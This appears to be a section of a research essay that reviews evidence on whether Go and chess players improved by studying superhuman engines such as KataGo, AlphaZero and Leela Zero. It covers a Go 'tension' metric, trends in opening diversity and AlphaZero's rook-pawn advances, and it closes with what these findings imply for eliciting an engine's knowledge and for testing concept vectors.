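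$$w_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}/L}\;\big|\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}\big|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_iE_j}}{19}$$

To calculate $\Delta_i$, the researchers add a stone at a random empty point and measure how much KataGo's prediction of who will own $i$ changes. They average the product $\Delta_i\Delta_j$ over five such stones, so two areas have a strong link if their predicted ownership tends to change together. The first factor weakens links across a large distance $d_{ij}$, and its range $L$ shrinks as the board fills. The factors $E_i$ and $E_j$ give more weight to groups in danger of capture and to large contested areas.

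Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. If the only link on the board joins two groups with strength 1, the tension is 1. Adding a second, separate pair linked with strength 1 leaves it at 1. If all four groups are linked to each other with strength 1, it rises to 3. Tension therefore depends on how entangled the fights are, not just on how many there are.

Cerioli and colleagues measured tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period, and added up the average tension over the first 200 moves. This total was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed above its pre-2008 level. Leela Zero's games had slightly more tension around the middle than recent professional games did.

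General improvement doesn't easily explain the rise in tension, because among amateurs, tension falls as skill increases. Beginners create a lot of tension by fighting in cramped areas and losing many stones. To separate this from the tension in expert games, Cerioli and colleagues plotted each set of games by the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones. Recent professionals were closer to the engines than earlier professionals were, mainly because their games had more captures.

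The researchers interpret this as better coordination across the whole board. But recent professionals also play slightly closer to the previous move, and more often in contact with enemy stones, than earlier professionals did. More captures, shorter distances between moves and more contact also distinguish beginners from experts. The changes are small, but they make it less clear that coordination accounts for the extra tension.

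To test whether move placement alone could explain tension, the researchers generated games that copied each type of player's spacing and contact habits but used no look-ahead. The games modeled on computer tournaments had the lowest tension of all, although the real tournament games had very high tension. This is fairly good evidence that the programs in those tournaments coordinated their moves, but it is less informative about the change in people.

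The timing also makes it harder to attribute the rise in tension to engines, because tension started to rise eight years before AlphaGo, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start to early programs such as Crazy Stone, but this is doubtful because Choi and colleagues found no improvement from its 2015 release. Online play or a changing mix of tournaments could have contributed. Cerioli and colleagues' statistical test fits a straight line through the whole period, so it shows that tension rose but can't show whether the trend changed in 2016.

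Cerioli and colleagues show that people now enter more complicated positions, but not that people play them better, because the study gives no comparable error rate for professionals before 2016. In positions that were still undecided, recent professionals made a move that lost more than three points 4.4% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the tournament programs. The professionals' error rate rose as the game went on.

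The study provides only a little evidence about memorisation. Tension peaks around moves 75 to 100, well beyond any opening a player could have learned by heart, so players must manage those positions themselves, but a memorised opening can still lead to a complicated middle game. A useful test would take positions from before and after 2016 with equal tension at move 80 and compare how many points the players lose over the next 20 moves. If recent players lose fewer, they have probably learned something beyond the opening.

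### New ideas, fewer openings

Learning from the same engines could make everyone play alike. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first moves of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. He found a surge of new openings in the early twentieth century, a decline during the Cold War, and faster change again with the internet and superhuman engines. The engines' effect on the distribution of opening moves was modest and brief by historical standards.

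Opening diversity has fallen recently. Beheim links this to a change in who plays whom, from many small groups of players to a few large ones, but engines may also have contributed. *The Dual Edges of AI* (2025), a second study by Choi's team, found that exposure to AI led players to converge on fewer patterns, according to Cerioli and colleagues.

Diversity can fall even as novelty rises. Suppose ten players each have a different favourite opening, and all switch to the same new one. The opening is new to the game, but variety falls from 3.3 bits to zero. Some of that loss is harmless, because players should abandon bad openings. But they also risk abandoning good ones because of an engine's arbitrary preference. Different AlphaZero training runs, for example, chose different defences in the Ruy Lopez.

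Go players deferred to authority long before they had engines. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised White's eighth move in a popular opening. Beheim notes that the move had a respectable record, but it disappeared from professional play soon afterwards. Players can adopt an engine's verdict in the same way, so when they abandon a move because of it, we learn little about whether they understood the objection.

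### AlphaZero's rook pawns

AlphaZero's best-known habit in chess was to push a rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board, far towards the enemy king. There the pawn takes squares away from the king and can support an attack many moves later. Players had used the idea before, but AlphaZero seemed to do it earlier and with less immediate justification.

Grandmasters studied AlphaZero's games. DeepMind released ten in December 2017 and another 200 a year later, and a book with many more followed in January 2019. That June, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, credited AlphaZero's influence and said "I have become a very different player in terms of style". His statement is good evidence that the games influenced him, but it doesn't show which ideas he adopted or whether they made him stronger.

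Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million decisions by elite players with the choices of strong engines. According to their abstract, the players' decisions improved fairly steadily over four decades, and the neural engines of the late 2010s have had no significant effect on the best players so far. (This is hard to reconcile with their introduction, where they write that these players improved markedly in the late 2010s.) Unlike Go players, grandmasters had been training with superhuman engines for over a decade before AlphaZero, so they may have had less to learn. The data also stop in 2021, only a year after Stockfish added a neural network.

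Average move quality cannot settle whether grandmasters adopted the rook-pawn advance, because a new habit can replace an equally good old one. Counting the advances before and after December 2017 would be more direct, but it would not distinguish fashion from understanding. For that, researchers would need to separate positions where a deep search favours the advance from those where it doesn't. These are invented rates at which grandmasters might play it:

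| | Advance is good | Advance is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Before AlphaZero | 20% | 5% |
| After, if players follow a fashion | 40% | 25% |
| After, if players know when it works | 40% | 5% |

The groups in the last two rows use AlphaZero's idea equally often where it works, but only the group in the last row has learned when to use it.

### What this means for elicitation

These players learned from engines that gave them only moves, lines and winning chances. This worked because they could check as many positions as they liked and change one move at a time. Seeing how the engine evaluates thousands of such changes gives a strong player a lot of material from which to infer a reason, even if neither the player nor the engine could state it. Like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles, these players gained a skill rather than an explicit account of what the engine knows.

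The method also depends on the engine's outputs being right, so it can pass on errors such as KataGo's misjudgement of rings of stones. It can also miss answers that the network finds and then discards, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles. Ordinary training with an engine can therefore teach players a lot without solving ELK.

Players' progress with ordinary engines sets a demanding standard for concept vectors. A fair trial would give one group of players a few hours with puzzles chosen by concept, give another group the same time with an ordinary engine and positions of their choice, and test both on new positions. If the second group did as well, the vectors would have added nothing for players. The vectors have the most room to improve on ordinary engine study by teaching faster. After February 2017, professionals' opening moves improved by about 0.12 percentage points per quarter, over nearly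 three years in which many of them studied with engines. A method that achieved the same improvement in an afternoon would be valuable even if players could have learned everything it taught from the engine's moves.
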